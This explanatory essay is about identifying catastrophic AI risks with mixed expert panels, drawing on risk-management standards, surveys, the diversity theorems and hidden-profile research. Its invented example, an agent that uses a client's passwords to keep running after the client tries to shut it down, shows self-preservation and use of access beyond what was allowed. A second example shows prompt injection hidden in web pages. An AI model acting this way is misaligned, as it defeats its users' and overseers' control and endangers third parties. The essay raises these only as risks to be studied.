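# Combining technical, economic, political and organisational expertise to identify catastrophic AI risks

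## What risk identification is and whose knowledge it needs

Risk identification is the first step of risk assessment. It means finding what could go wrong with an activity, and what could cause it, before estimating how likely each outcome is or deciding whether to accept it. For advanced AI systems, the possible outcomes include mass deaths and the breakdown of political order, and several causes can combine to produce them. A fault in a model may do harm only because the company released the model early, and it may have done so because a competitor was about to do the same. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to find the fault, a manager knows why the release date moved, and an economist may have studied similar races in other industries. Risk managers in aviation, finance and nuclear power have long had methods for combining such knowledge, and researchers have begun to adapt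 these methods to AI companies.

### Risk and the three steps of assessment

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk management* (2018), the guidelines that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes as ISO 31000. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. A risk source is anything that, alone or in combination, could give rise to a risk, so it can be a software bug, a bonus scheme or an election. ISO says organisations should identify risks whether or not they control the sources. The guidelines are advisory, and ISO does not allow their use for certification. A committee is now drafting a third edition to replace the 2018 one.

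For AI, Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, prefer a plainer definition of risk, the possibility that an undesired event will occur. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. An AGI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is one whose stated goal is to build it.) The choice of definition matters because ISO measures the risks an organisation faces against that organisation's own objectives. A company could meet all its objectives while its product did great damage to people who had never bought it. On a literal reading, that damage counts as a risk only if avoiding it was one of the objectives. ISO does ask decision-makers to weigh the consequences for outsiders when they evaluate risks, but they do this only after the risks have been identified.

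Koessler and Schuett loosely define catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Their definition includes human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf's scheme for rating AI risks, which they discuss, sets a far lower threshold and counts a death or a permanent total disability as catastrophic. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a risk and still disagree about whether it is catastrophic, so whoever runs an exercise has to state the threshold at the start.

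Risk sources have their own sources. For example, a model's ability to deceive its testers is a source of the larger risk that people lose control of it, and that ability has causes in how the developers trained the model. Koessler and Schuett therefore often treat a risk source as an intermediate risk, which a company can assess separately. This helps a panel (the people whose judgements an exercise collects), because many people who cannot say anything useful about how civilisation might collapse can say what would make a particular safeguard fail.

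ISO divides risk assessment into three steps:

- **Identification:** people find, recognise and describe the risks.
- **Analysis:** they work out the causes, consequences and likelihood of each risk, and how well existing safeguards work.
- **Evaluation:** they compare the results with criteria for how much risk the organisation may take, and decide whether to do nothing further, consider treating the risk or go back for more analysis.

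Treatment, which means doing something about the risk, comes after the assessment. A companion volume, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Risk management* (2019), numbered IEC 31010, catalogues techniques for carrying out the three steps.

The steps and the call for mixed expertise were both established before they were applied to AI. One of ISO's aims for consultation is to "bring different areas of expertise together for each step" of the process. ISO also tells organisations to examine the political, legal, economic and technological conditions around them, and warns that organisational factors can be a source of risk. But IEC acknowledges that most of the techniques in the catalogue originated in the technical domain, so a company that borrows one should check whether it allows for non-technical causes.

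### Misuse, accidents and structural risks

Until 2019, most writers on the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse risks and accident risks. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as when a criminal fakes a colleague's voice to trick an employee into handing over a password. Accident risks come from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal because it directs attention to the final cause of a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risks arise from the interaction of economic, political and social forces, and they can exist even when no system malfunctions and nobody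 intends harm.

Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. AI that collects and processes surveillance data better could let a rival track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from it. A government that fears for its weapons then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system were used in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They also point to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, but no one blames a technical failure.

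Structural risks differ from misuse and accidents in whether the danger would have gone away if one person or organisation had acted differently. Stopping the criminal prevents the misuse, and a more careful engineer may prevent the accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many structural cases the level of risk would stay basically the same, because the next person in the same position would face the same pressures.

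A fatal crash in early 2018, in which one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit a pedestrian, shows how much a purely technical inquiry can miss. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators then found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. A computer vision specialist asked beforehand what could go wrong might have examined the detection software at length without learning that the brake was off. The engineers knew it was off, managers were in a position to know why, and someone who studies markets could have said that firms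 under such competition tend to trade safety for appearances.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that the scientists, engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy should be joined by social scientists and historians, since many of them spend their careers studying how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. Both authors still want technical experts involved. A political scientist who wants to know whether AI threatens submarines, for example, has to learn from an engineer what the sensors and software can do.

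The three kinds overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Critics have also objected to the labels. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the term "structural risk" could be kept for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that this category would have vague boundaries. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people readily blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX while calling them accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If he is right about how people hear the word, a company could use it to excuse itself. The vagueness does little harm to risk identification, because a panel can ask of any event who might cause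 it deliberately, how it might happen by mistake and what pressures make it likely, and write down all the answers without classifying them.

### Techniques that combine viewpoints

If the causes come from several fields, a company needs a way to get people from those fields to work on one problem. Koessler and Schuett looked for techniques that could do this. They began with the IEC's catalogue and added techniques from finance, aviation, the nuclear industry and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100. They then excluded four groups:

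- techniques that apply only to a company's business risks, because a catastrophe affects the whole of society;
- techniques that neglect improbable extreme events;
- techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because they saw no routine task at an AGI company that could lead to catastrophe if someone did it wrong;
- many techniques for testing the reliability of hardware, because they judged hardware failure much less critical for catastrophic risks from AI.

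The last two exclusions are provisional. Koessler and Schuett would reconsider the methods for routine work if, for example, companies assigned employees to oversee a dangerous AI system.

Of the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett prioritised those that can handle complex interactions between events and those that help combine the views of people with different knowledge. These people may be experts from different fields, "e.g. technical, economic, or political", or employees in different positions, such as researcher, engineer or manager. Both priorities stem from the complexity of catastrophic AI risks, which involve technical, economic, political and societal factors that affect one another. Koessler and Schuett did not test mixed panels against uniform ones, so their paper gives a reason to expect that mixing helps but does not measure how much.

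In their summary, Koessler and Schuett credit three of the ten remaining techniques with helping to combine different viewpoints. In causal mapping, a group draws a diagram of events, with arrows showing which influence which. The Delphi technique collects experts' answers in several anonymous rounds. In cross-impact analysis, participants estimate how likely each event is, alone and given each of the others. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" Delphi, "recommend" causal mapping and "encourage" cross-impact analysis, which is complicated and slow. All three allow people to take part remotely and anonymously, and anonymity matters when a junior engineer and a senior manager sit on the same panel.

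Koessler and Schuett class Delphi, causal mapping and cross-impact analysis as techniques of risk analysis. Under identification they put scenario analysis (imagining possible futures and looking for the dangers in each), the fishbone method (working back from a bad outcome to its causes) and classifications of risk. A company should still involve other fields in identifying risks, rather than bringing them in only to analyse a list its specialists have drawn up. Koessler and Schuett do not propose that sequence. They say that some techniques contain elements of several steps, and they recommend workshops across departments for risk assessment in general. The IEC groups the techniques differently, listing Delphi with brainstorming, interviews and surveys as a way of eliciting views from stakeholders and experts, and putting causal mapping and cross-impact analysis under dependencies and interactions.

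Risk identification and risk analysis overlap in practice because the same technique can do both. A group that draws a causal map begins by brainstorming events, and these may be risks and risk sources that nobody had listed. Cross-impact analysis likewise needs a set of contributing events before anyone can estimate how they affect one another. Whether Delphi identifies new risks depends on the first question. If a company asks its panel how likely the product is to leak customers' data within a year, it gets estimates for one risk that it had already thought of. If it asks "what could go wrong?", the first round produces a list of risks, and the panel can estimate their likelihoods in later rounds. Any of the three techniques can identify risks as well as analyse them if it starts with an open question like this.

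### The running case

The example from here on is an invented company that is about to release an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Business clients will use it to browse the web, write code and make purchases. The company wants to identify catastrophic risks before the release, a practice with wide support. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, 98% of whom agreed at least somewhat that AGI companies should assess risks before they deploy a model. The company's panel has five members, and the facilitator runs the exercise without giving any judgements. When asked what could go wrong, each member names a different risk first.

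| Panel member | Risk named first | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | Training rewards the agent for finishing tasks, and it learns to get round its limits. It finds passwords in a client's files and uses them to keep running after the client has tried to shut it down. | Accident |
| Security engineer | Criminals hide instructions in ordinary web pages. Agents that read the pages carry out the instructions, and thousands of them attack hospitals and power companies at once. | Misuse |
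| Product manager | Trial customers dislike having to approve every purchase and every piece of code. A rival will launch within weeks, so the company switches the approval step off by default. | Structural |
| Economist | Agents at many firms react to the same news and place the same orders within minutes. A local shortage of medicines becomes an international one. | Structural |
| Political scientist | During an international crisis a government finds the agents inside its networks, takes them for a hostile state's attack and retaliates. | Structural |

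The labels in the last column are rough. The security engineer's risk, for example, is partly a technical fault, because the criminals could do nothing if the agent reliably ignored instructions from strangers. Unlike the other answers, the product manager's describes a risk source rather than a catastrophe, and most companies would treat it as an ordinary decision about product convenience. Its importance becomes clear only alongside the other answers. Without the approval step, no employee of the client sees the code that a hijacked agent is about to run. If that code attacks a power company abroad during a crisis, the government there has to decide within hours who sent it, so the risk the security engineer described becomes the one the political scientist described.

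The company could keep the approval step. The economist would then want to know how many clients would move to the rival, whose agent might not ask for approval.

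## Why a mixed group finds more risks than experts of one kind

A panel can help answer both the economist's question of how many clients would move to the rival if the company kept the approval step and the broader question of what could go wrong. The first answer is a number and the second is a list, so the facilitator has to combine the members' answers differently. The list should include every risk that any member noticed. If only the political scientist thinks of a government mistaking the agents for a foreign attack, that risk still goes on the list, whereas a majority vote would remove it by four to one. For the number, the facilitator usually takes some kind of average, which one unusual answer should shift but not replace.

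A mixed group finds more risks because people with different training overlook different things. Its combined estimate of each risk can also be more accurate, because people who reason differently tend to err in different directions and their errors partly cancel. A group may get one benefit without the other. Someone whose estimates are wildly wrong can still be the only person to notice a risk, and an excellent forecaster may notice no risks that the others missed.

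Keeping every risk that any expert lists also lets in mistaken entries. This is usually worth accepting at this stage, because the panel can discard a far-fetched risk during analysis, but nobody will estimate the likelihood of a risk that is not on the list.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose that member i of a panel, working alone, names a particular risk with probability pᵢ. The same member misses it with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the members' misses are independent of one another, the chance that everyone misses the risk is the product of those individual chances, and the chance that at least one person names it is

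1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person independently names a given risk in their own field with probability 0.6 and one in another field with probability 0.1. Five engineers then find a given technical risk with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and a given economic risk with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Replacing two of the engineers with an economist and a political scientist lowers the chance of finding the technical risk to 1 − 0.4³ × 0.9², or 95%, and raises the chance of finding the economic risk to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or 74%.

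| Kind of risk | Five engineers | Three engineers, an economist and a political scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 99% | 95% |
| Economic | 41% | 74% |
| Political | 41% | 74% |

The mixed panel finds four percentage points fewer of the technical risks than the engineers do, but 33 points more of each other kind, because adding more experts of the same kind has diminishing returns. Three engineers alone find 94% of the technical risks, so a fourth and a fifth can add little, whereas the first economist cuts the chance of missing an economic risk by more than half. If there were ten risks of each kind, the engineers would find about 18 of the 30 and the mixed panel about 24. On these numbers, the engineers would do better only if technical risks made up more than about 89% of the total.

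Independence is a strong assumption, because engineers who took the same courses and read the same papers tend to know and miss the same risks. Suppose half of the technical risks are well known and half are obscure, and each engineer names a well-known risk with probability 0.9 and an obscure one with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but five engineers now find 92% of the technical risks instead of 99%, and they miss about one in six of the obscure ones. If all five engineers thought exactly alike, they would find 60%, the same as one engineer.

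Two people who tend to overlook different risks can together find more than they would if their oversights were independent. If each names half of all risks, together they find half when their lists are identical, three quarters when the lists are independent, and all of them when the lists don't overlap. A facilitator choosing a second member therefore gains more from someone who overlooks different risks than from someone who is skilled but overlooks the same ones.

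Outsiders cannot easily tell whether people formed their views independently. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. Other respondents thought the risk was low, and some said that too little was known to estimate it. The three professors may have reached their answers separately, but if they persuaded one another, a facilitator who treated the answers as independent would give one opinion too much weight.

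### Does background change what people see in AI?

The mixed panel does better because, in this example, people name a risk in their own field with probability 0.6 and a risk outside it with probability 0.1. If the second probability were 0.3, five engineers would find 83% of the economic risks and the mixed panel 90%, so the case for including an economist would be much weaker. The real gap depends on how much a person's background limits what they notice.

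A direct test would ask people from several professions the same open question and compare their lists. Existing surveys only come close to this. The best evidence on AI researchers comes from a survey with thousands of free-text answers, which Ananya Karanam of University College London and her colleagues sorted by hand. She reports in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that no single worry dominated. Malicious use accounted for 11%, misuse for 10%, misinformation for 9% and jobs for 7%, while only 3% of the researchers worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Still, several of the most common worries among these technically trained people are more about society than about the software itself.

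A smaller poll supports the same conclusion. The technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that all of them had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% saw malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, economic upheaval and weaker institutions. Fewer chose misalignment, in which systems pursue goals contrary to what people intended. If these answers are representative, 0.1 is too low an estimate of the chance that a technical person thinks of an economic or political risk, at least in broad outline. However, a risk list needs to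 explain how a risk such as concentration of power would come about, which is much harder than naming it.

Malicious use accounts for 11% in Karanam's count and 37.9% in the Cybernews poll. Cybernews asked about the main danger over a fixed period and reported the answers under a few broad headings. Karanam's team started with free text and divided it into many topics, which makes each topic's share smaller. The gap therefore does not mean that the two groups of researchers disagree.

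Researchers in AI also differ among themselves. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried, though the survey does not show whether their unfamiliarity with the arguments causes the lack of worry or results from it. The invented company's machine-learning researcher named the risk of an agent that keeps itself running after a client has tried to shut it down, which is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence. Since most of Field's experts did not know the term, another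 researcher with the same job title might well have named a different risk.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that even researchers who specialise in AI catastrophes disagreed considerably about which of several scenarios was most likely. The scenarios included deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI helps to bring about.

Finance experts discuss a different set of mechanisms. Duncan Weldon's column *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, September 2026) mentions the fear of extinction and then discusses overvalued shares and the circular financing of AI companies. The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of finance experts whether the amount of money invested in AI endangered the wider economy and whether the flow of money within the industry increased the danger. Some of their answers appear in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy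 Have Too Much Riding on AI?*. Loretta Mester agreed that there was a danger, pointing out that the largest providers of computing power had taken on more debt and that suppliers were funding their own customers. John Cochrane disagreed because he thought the biggest dangers were those that hit many industries at once, such as war. Darrell Duffie thought the circular financing made the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker replied in effect that it kept losses inside the AI sector and away from banks and pension funds.

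Other surveys of people in finance and business find similar concerns. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, 87% of market participants named AI as a threat to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. The survey had only 23 respondents, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). They mentioned cyberattacks as well as complex financing and disappointing earnings (Schroeder, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, 2026). The 151 business economists in NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) were optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly attentive to the financial risks of funding AI infrastructure.

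The surveys do not show that economists see financial risks where engineers see faults and attacks, because the two groups were asked different questions. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of profession from the effect of the question. The finance experts were asked about finance, and an engineer asked about financial stability would presumably also talk about debt. The Clark Center's panel was not asked about agents that resist being shut down. The same problem affects a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI and national security, in which 52% rated the discovery and weaponisation of software vulnerabilities a critical risk.

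Large samples do not remove problems with wording and selection. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the biggest of its kind at the time, led to headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the survey's design may have favoured alarming answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of AI's economic effects from 69 economists, 52 specialists who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 ordinary people, according to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The forecasts were about growth, so they cannot show which group would think of which catastrophe. But the economists' reasons, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, suggest what economists add to a discussion. They pointed out that power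 plants and data centres take years to build and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some also raised existential risk, so their training had not limited them to economic dangers.

A common questionnaire, like the one all 272 experts used to rate risks in a Delphi study that MIT Sloan describes, would make comparison easier. But rating a risk that someone else has written down is a different skill from thinking of it unprompted, which is the skill the coverage formula concerns.

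Interviews get closer to unprompted answers, though they are weaker evidence. WIRED asked specialists about the dangers of AI, and Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises what they said. Steph Guerra, a biologist, described the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens. Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on AI safety, feared the use of AI to run nuclear systems. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned about the concentration of technological power and the race between the United States and China, which a political scientist might also have named. Journalists choose interviewees for their specialisms, which partly explains the match between field and answer.

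How closely a person works with the technology may matter as well as their field. A survey of AI researchers, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), found "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology" than public debate suggests. In the running case, the product manager's contribution also comes from her position rather than her training. She knows that the approval step is off by default because she attended the meeting where the company decided it.

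### Why variety can improve an estimate

In the earlier example of the clients who might leave, the security engineer guesses that 10% of them will go, the product manager 20% and the economist 60%. The company keeps the approval step, and 25% leave. The mean of the three guesses is 30%, which is off by five percentage points, while the individual guesses are off by 15, five and 35 points.

An identity in elementary algebra explains why the mean did so well. Write t for the true value, xᵢ for each estimate and m for the mean of the estimates. Each person's error has two parts:

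xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains is the average of (xᵢ − m)², which is the variance of the estimates, plus (m − t)², which is the squared error of the mean. Rearranging gives

squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the estimates

In the example, the squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average about 492. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 100 and 900, which average about 467. The difference is 25, the square of the mean's error of five. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised this identity as the diversity prediction theorem in his book *The Difference* (2007).

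Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the group's mean estimate is never larger than the average squared error of its members. It can be larger than the best member's, and here it only equals that of the best member, the product manager. The company could have saved effort by asking only her if it had known beforehand that her estimate would be the closest.

Although the variance is subtracted, more variety does not always reduce the group's error, because changing one person's estimate also changes the average squared error. Suppose the economist had said 90 instead of 60. The variance would rise from 467 to 1,267, but the average squared error would rise from 492 to 1,492. The mean would move from 30 to 40, and its squared error would rise from 25 to 225. More variety reduces the error of the mean only if the variance rises by more than the average squared error. The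 identity holds for any set of numbers, including random ones, so it cannot by itself show that a mixed panel forecasts well.

What helps is a difference in the direction of people's mistakes. Three engineers who share an exaggerated idea of how impatient customers are might say 40, 50 and 60. They appear to disagree quite a lot, yet their mean is 25 points too high, because all three err on the same side. An economist who knows how seldom firms in other industries change suppliers could bring that mean down even with a poor estimate of her own, provided it was too low. (Whether the plain mean is the right average for probabilities, and whose estimates deserve more weight, are further questions.)

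### The dispute over whether diversity beats ability

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a much bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They offered a theorem to the effect that a random group can beat a group of the best individuals. Admirers have used it to defend mixed teams and even democracy.

Hong and Page model a problem with many possible solutions, one of which is the best. Each solver has a method for moving from one solution to a better one and stops when the method can't improve the solution any further. In a group, when one member gets stuck, another takes over, until nobody can make further progress. Hong and Page assume that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that for every other solution someone in the population can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average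 than all the rest. They then draw a large pool of solvers, in which the same method may occur many times, and compare a random group with a group of the top performers. If the pool and the groups are large enough, the random group does better.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver A can get from 1 or 2 straight to 4 but gets stuck at 3, so it scores 3.75 on average over the four starting points. Solver B gets stuck at 1 and 2 but can get from 3 to 4, so it averages 2.75. Adding more A's to a team of A's doesn't help, because they all get stuck at 3, but A and B together always reach 4. If teams are drawn at random from a population that is half A's and half B's, pairs average 3.63, which is worse than two A's because some pairs consist of two B's. Random teams of three average 3.81 and teams of five 3.95, so both do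 better on average than any number of A's. In a large pool the top performers are all A's, so a company that recruited by individual score would hire only A's.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argued that the theorem contained an error and, once corrected, amounted to little more than its own assumptions. A large enough random group will contain every method in the population, and Hong and Page had assumed that all the methods together could solve the problem. The group of top performers consists of one method repeated. Hong and Page had also run computer simulations in which random groups did better. Thompson thought these showed that randomness helps in searching for solutions, which was already well known, but showed nothing about diversity among people.

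Page replied to her, and others have since taken sides. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original reading of the simulations in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He argued that the groups succeeded because their members used different methods, and that drawing members at random was only a way to get such groups. Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the problems in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Hong and Page had assigned values to the solutions at random, so doing well on one problem gave a solver no particular advantage on the next. When Grim and colleagues made the problems more orderly, expertise carried over from one to another, and groups of high performers could do better.

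The harshest critique is *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), which also tries to rebut Page's reply. It gives counterexamples that arise when some assumptions are dropped, and argues that certain assumptions, notably that solvers are copied and then selected at random, have nothing to do with diversity or ability. Under assumptions meant to make the comparison fairer, it derives the opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". It also criticises the diversity prediction theorem.

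Thompson is right about how the theorem works. As the example with A and B shows, nearly all the effect comes from the copies. This weakens the case for mixed panels less than the tone of the dispute might suggest. Five people with the same training are rather like five A's, and the coverage formula captures this without relying on weak solvers beating strong ones. The theorem doesn't justify replacing the company's security engineer with someone who has no relevant expertise. Another reason not to rely on it here is that Hong and Page's solvers always recognise a better solution when a colleague shows them one. A panel that hears about a government retaliating against a hijacked purchasing agent has no such sure way to judge the suggestion, and may dismiss it even if it is the one the panel most needs.

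### Why a meeting does not pool what people know

Both the coverage formula and the identity for estimates assume that everything a member knows reaches the facilitator. Psychologists have shown by experiment that this does not always happen.

Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), in *Pooling of unshared information in group decision making*, asked students in groups of four to choose among three hypothetical candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A was the best, with eight good, four bad and four neutral, while the other two each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each member. Together, the members still had all of A's good points, but each alone had reason to prefer someone else. Psychologists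 call this arrangement a hidden profile.

When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with 18% when A's good points were divided among the members. Members could have put the information together by telling one another what they had read, but they mostly discussed what they already had in common and whatever supported the preferences they had brought with them.

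The coverage formula accounts for part of this. Suppose each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. The discussion favours common knowledge even if nobody is timid or secretive, because a common fact has four chances of being mentioned. Preferences make the imbalance worse, because a member who already favours another candidate has little reason to volunteer a point in A's favour.

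*Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (Li Lu, Y. Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the experiments that followed, covering 65 studies and 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned facts that all members already knew far more than unique facts, which only one member knew, by two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Decisions were better when members mentioned more of the available unique facts, and this share predicted good decisions more strongly than the share of the conversation spent on such facts. For a risk panel, this suggests that getting each separate piece of knowledge stated at least once matters more than discussing any of it at length.

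The eightfold figure does not apply directly to risk identification. Experimenters design hidden profiles so that what everyone knows points to the wrong answer, which seldom happens with real knowledge. The groups also had to agree on one choice, whereas a panel listing risks can keep every suggestion. But the preference for common knowledge does not depend on those features, and a mixed panel is unusually exposed to it because the company invited each member for knowing things the others do not.

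In the company's case, all five members have read about criminals hiding instructions in web pages, so a meeting could easily spend an hour on that. The product manager may not mention that the approval step is off, because she assumes the engineers know, and the engineers, who last saw the product with the step on, have no reason to ask.

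## Choosing participants and getting employees to speak openly

The facilitator will learn that the approval step is switched off only if someone on the panel knows and mentions it. Careful recruitment makes it more likely that the panel includes someone who knows. Whether she speaks up depends on what she expects to happen to her, and to the release, if she does.

### Finding the gaps in a panel

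A company in a hurry tends to invite people who are senior, available and already known to the organiser. A better procedure starts from the causes of harm and works back to the people who understand them:

1. The facilitator lists the kinds of risk source that matter for the product.
2. Beside each, the facilitator names the panel members with direct knowledge, meaning that they have worked on that source or studied it themselves. Hearing about it from a colleague does not count.
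3. The facilitator marks every row without a name as a gap.
4. The facilitator recruits for the largest gap first and then redraws the table, because a new member may cover several rows or point out a source that needs a row of its own.

Nobody has estimated likelihoods at this stage, so the facilitator needs a cruder measure of a gap's size. They could count how many of the risks already named depend on that source. The invented company's table uses the five answers its members gave at the start.

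| Kind of risk source | Members with direct knowledge | Named risks that depend on it | Person to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clients set up and supervise the agent | Nobody | 5 | Systems administrator at a trial client |
| How the company would stop every agent at once | Nobody | 4 | Engineer who handles emergencies |
| Default settings and the release date | Product manager | 4 | |
| How hospitals, power companies and medicine suppliers work | Nobody | 2 | Hospital pharmacist or grid operator |
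| What training rewards the agent for | Machine-learning researcher | 2 | |
| Techniques that attackers use | Security engineer | 2 | |
| How firms react to the same news | Economist | 1 | |
| How governments respond to cyberattacks | Political scientist | 1 | |

The product manager has heard trial customers complain about the agent but has never watched a customer install it, so the first row counts as a gap. To fill it, the company recruits a systems administrator from a trial client. She tells the panel that her firm gave the agent an administrator's password because setting up a restricted account would have taken a week. The machine-learning researcher had imagined an agent that searches a client's files for passwords, but the agent at this client would not need to search because it already has one.

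The count depends on which risks the existing members thought of, so a source of risk that none of them has considered gets no row and nobody recruits for it. The facilitator can ask each member whom they would consult about the product, but people tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do. Asking for someone they often disagree with should produce more useful names.

### What insiders and outsiders know

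Employees see only some of the facts about their company, depending on their job. The entries below are inferences from what each job involves, so a facilitator should check whether they hold for the people available.

| Role | Tends to know | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | How the model behaved in training and tests | How clients will use it |
| Engineer | Which safeguards run in the released product | Why managers chose the deadline |
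| Security | How attackers get in | Harm that needs no attacker |
| Product | What customers want and which settings they change | Rare harms that no trial customer has met |
| Legal | Contract terms and duties to report | Dangers that break no law |
| Policy | What governments plan to require | Shortcuts in the code |
| Finance | Which sales targets the release has to meet | Costs that fall on people outside the company |
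| Management | What rivals are doing and why the date moved | Bad news that staff soften on its way up |

Some of the most useful entries concern ordinary decisions. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to consider human and organisational factors as well as technical ones, which they say people in aviation have learned to do over recent decades. A finance officer who knows that the company must reach a sales target by June can explain why nobody wants to restore the approval step, even if she does not know how the agent works.

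Outsiders know things that employees wouldn't learn in any job at the company. An economist can say how buyers behave when they all receive the same signal, and a political scientist can say how long a government usually takes to decide who attacked it. Specialists in the affected industry know what would limit a harm. A hospital pharmacist may point out that hospitals keep several weeks' stock of most medicines, so a shortage the economist predicts would take longer to hurt patients, or that they keep only a few days' stock of certain cancer drugs.

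People who would bear the harm also belong among the candidates, even if they have no specialist training. A patient who depends on one of those drugs, for example, knows what happens when it is late. Koessler and Schuett repeat the risk-assessment standards' advice to include a variety of stakeholders when a problem is new and complex and there is little past experience to go on.

Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are most useful once there is a list of risks, because they have practised turning vague worries into probabilities. They would not know from that skill alone that a client had given the AI agent an administrator's password, so they cannot replace the administrator.

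Outsiders are freer to criticise because the company does not control their careers, but they depend on it for facts, such as the emergency brake being switched off at Uber. Employees have these facts but might share the company's assumptions about which ones matter, so a panel benefits from including both groups.

### Eligibility and panel size

Job titles are a poor test of eligibility, because people in the same profession can differ greatly in what they know, as Field's survey of AI experts showed. A facilitator can instead ask each candidate to describe something they have seen go wrong with the risk source. Someone with direct knowledge will usually have an example with details that are not in the newspapers.

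Members also need to understand the exercise. Koessler and Schuett warn that the results may be less useful, or even create a false sense of security, when participants do not know the technique or the subject. They suggest that companies hire or contract experienced risk analysts. A short practice round on an unrelated product would also help the facilitator see which members have misunderstood the questions.

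The coverage formula gives a rough guide to panel size. With the same invented probability of 0.6, a second specialist raises coverage of a field from 60% to 84%, or less if the two share blind spots, while a fourth adds fewer than four percentage points. Two specialists per field is therefore a reasonable target, and it leaves the field covered if one of them drops out.

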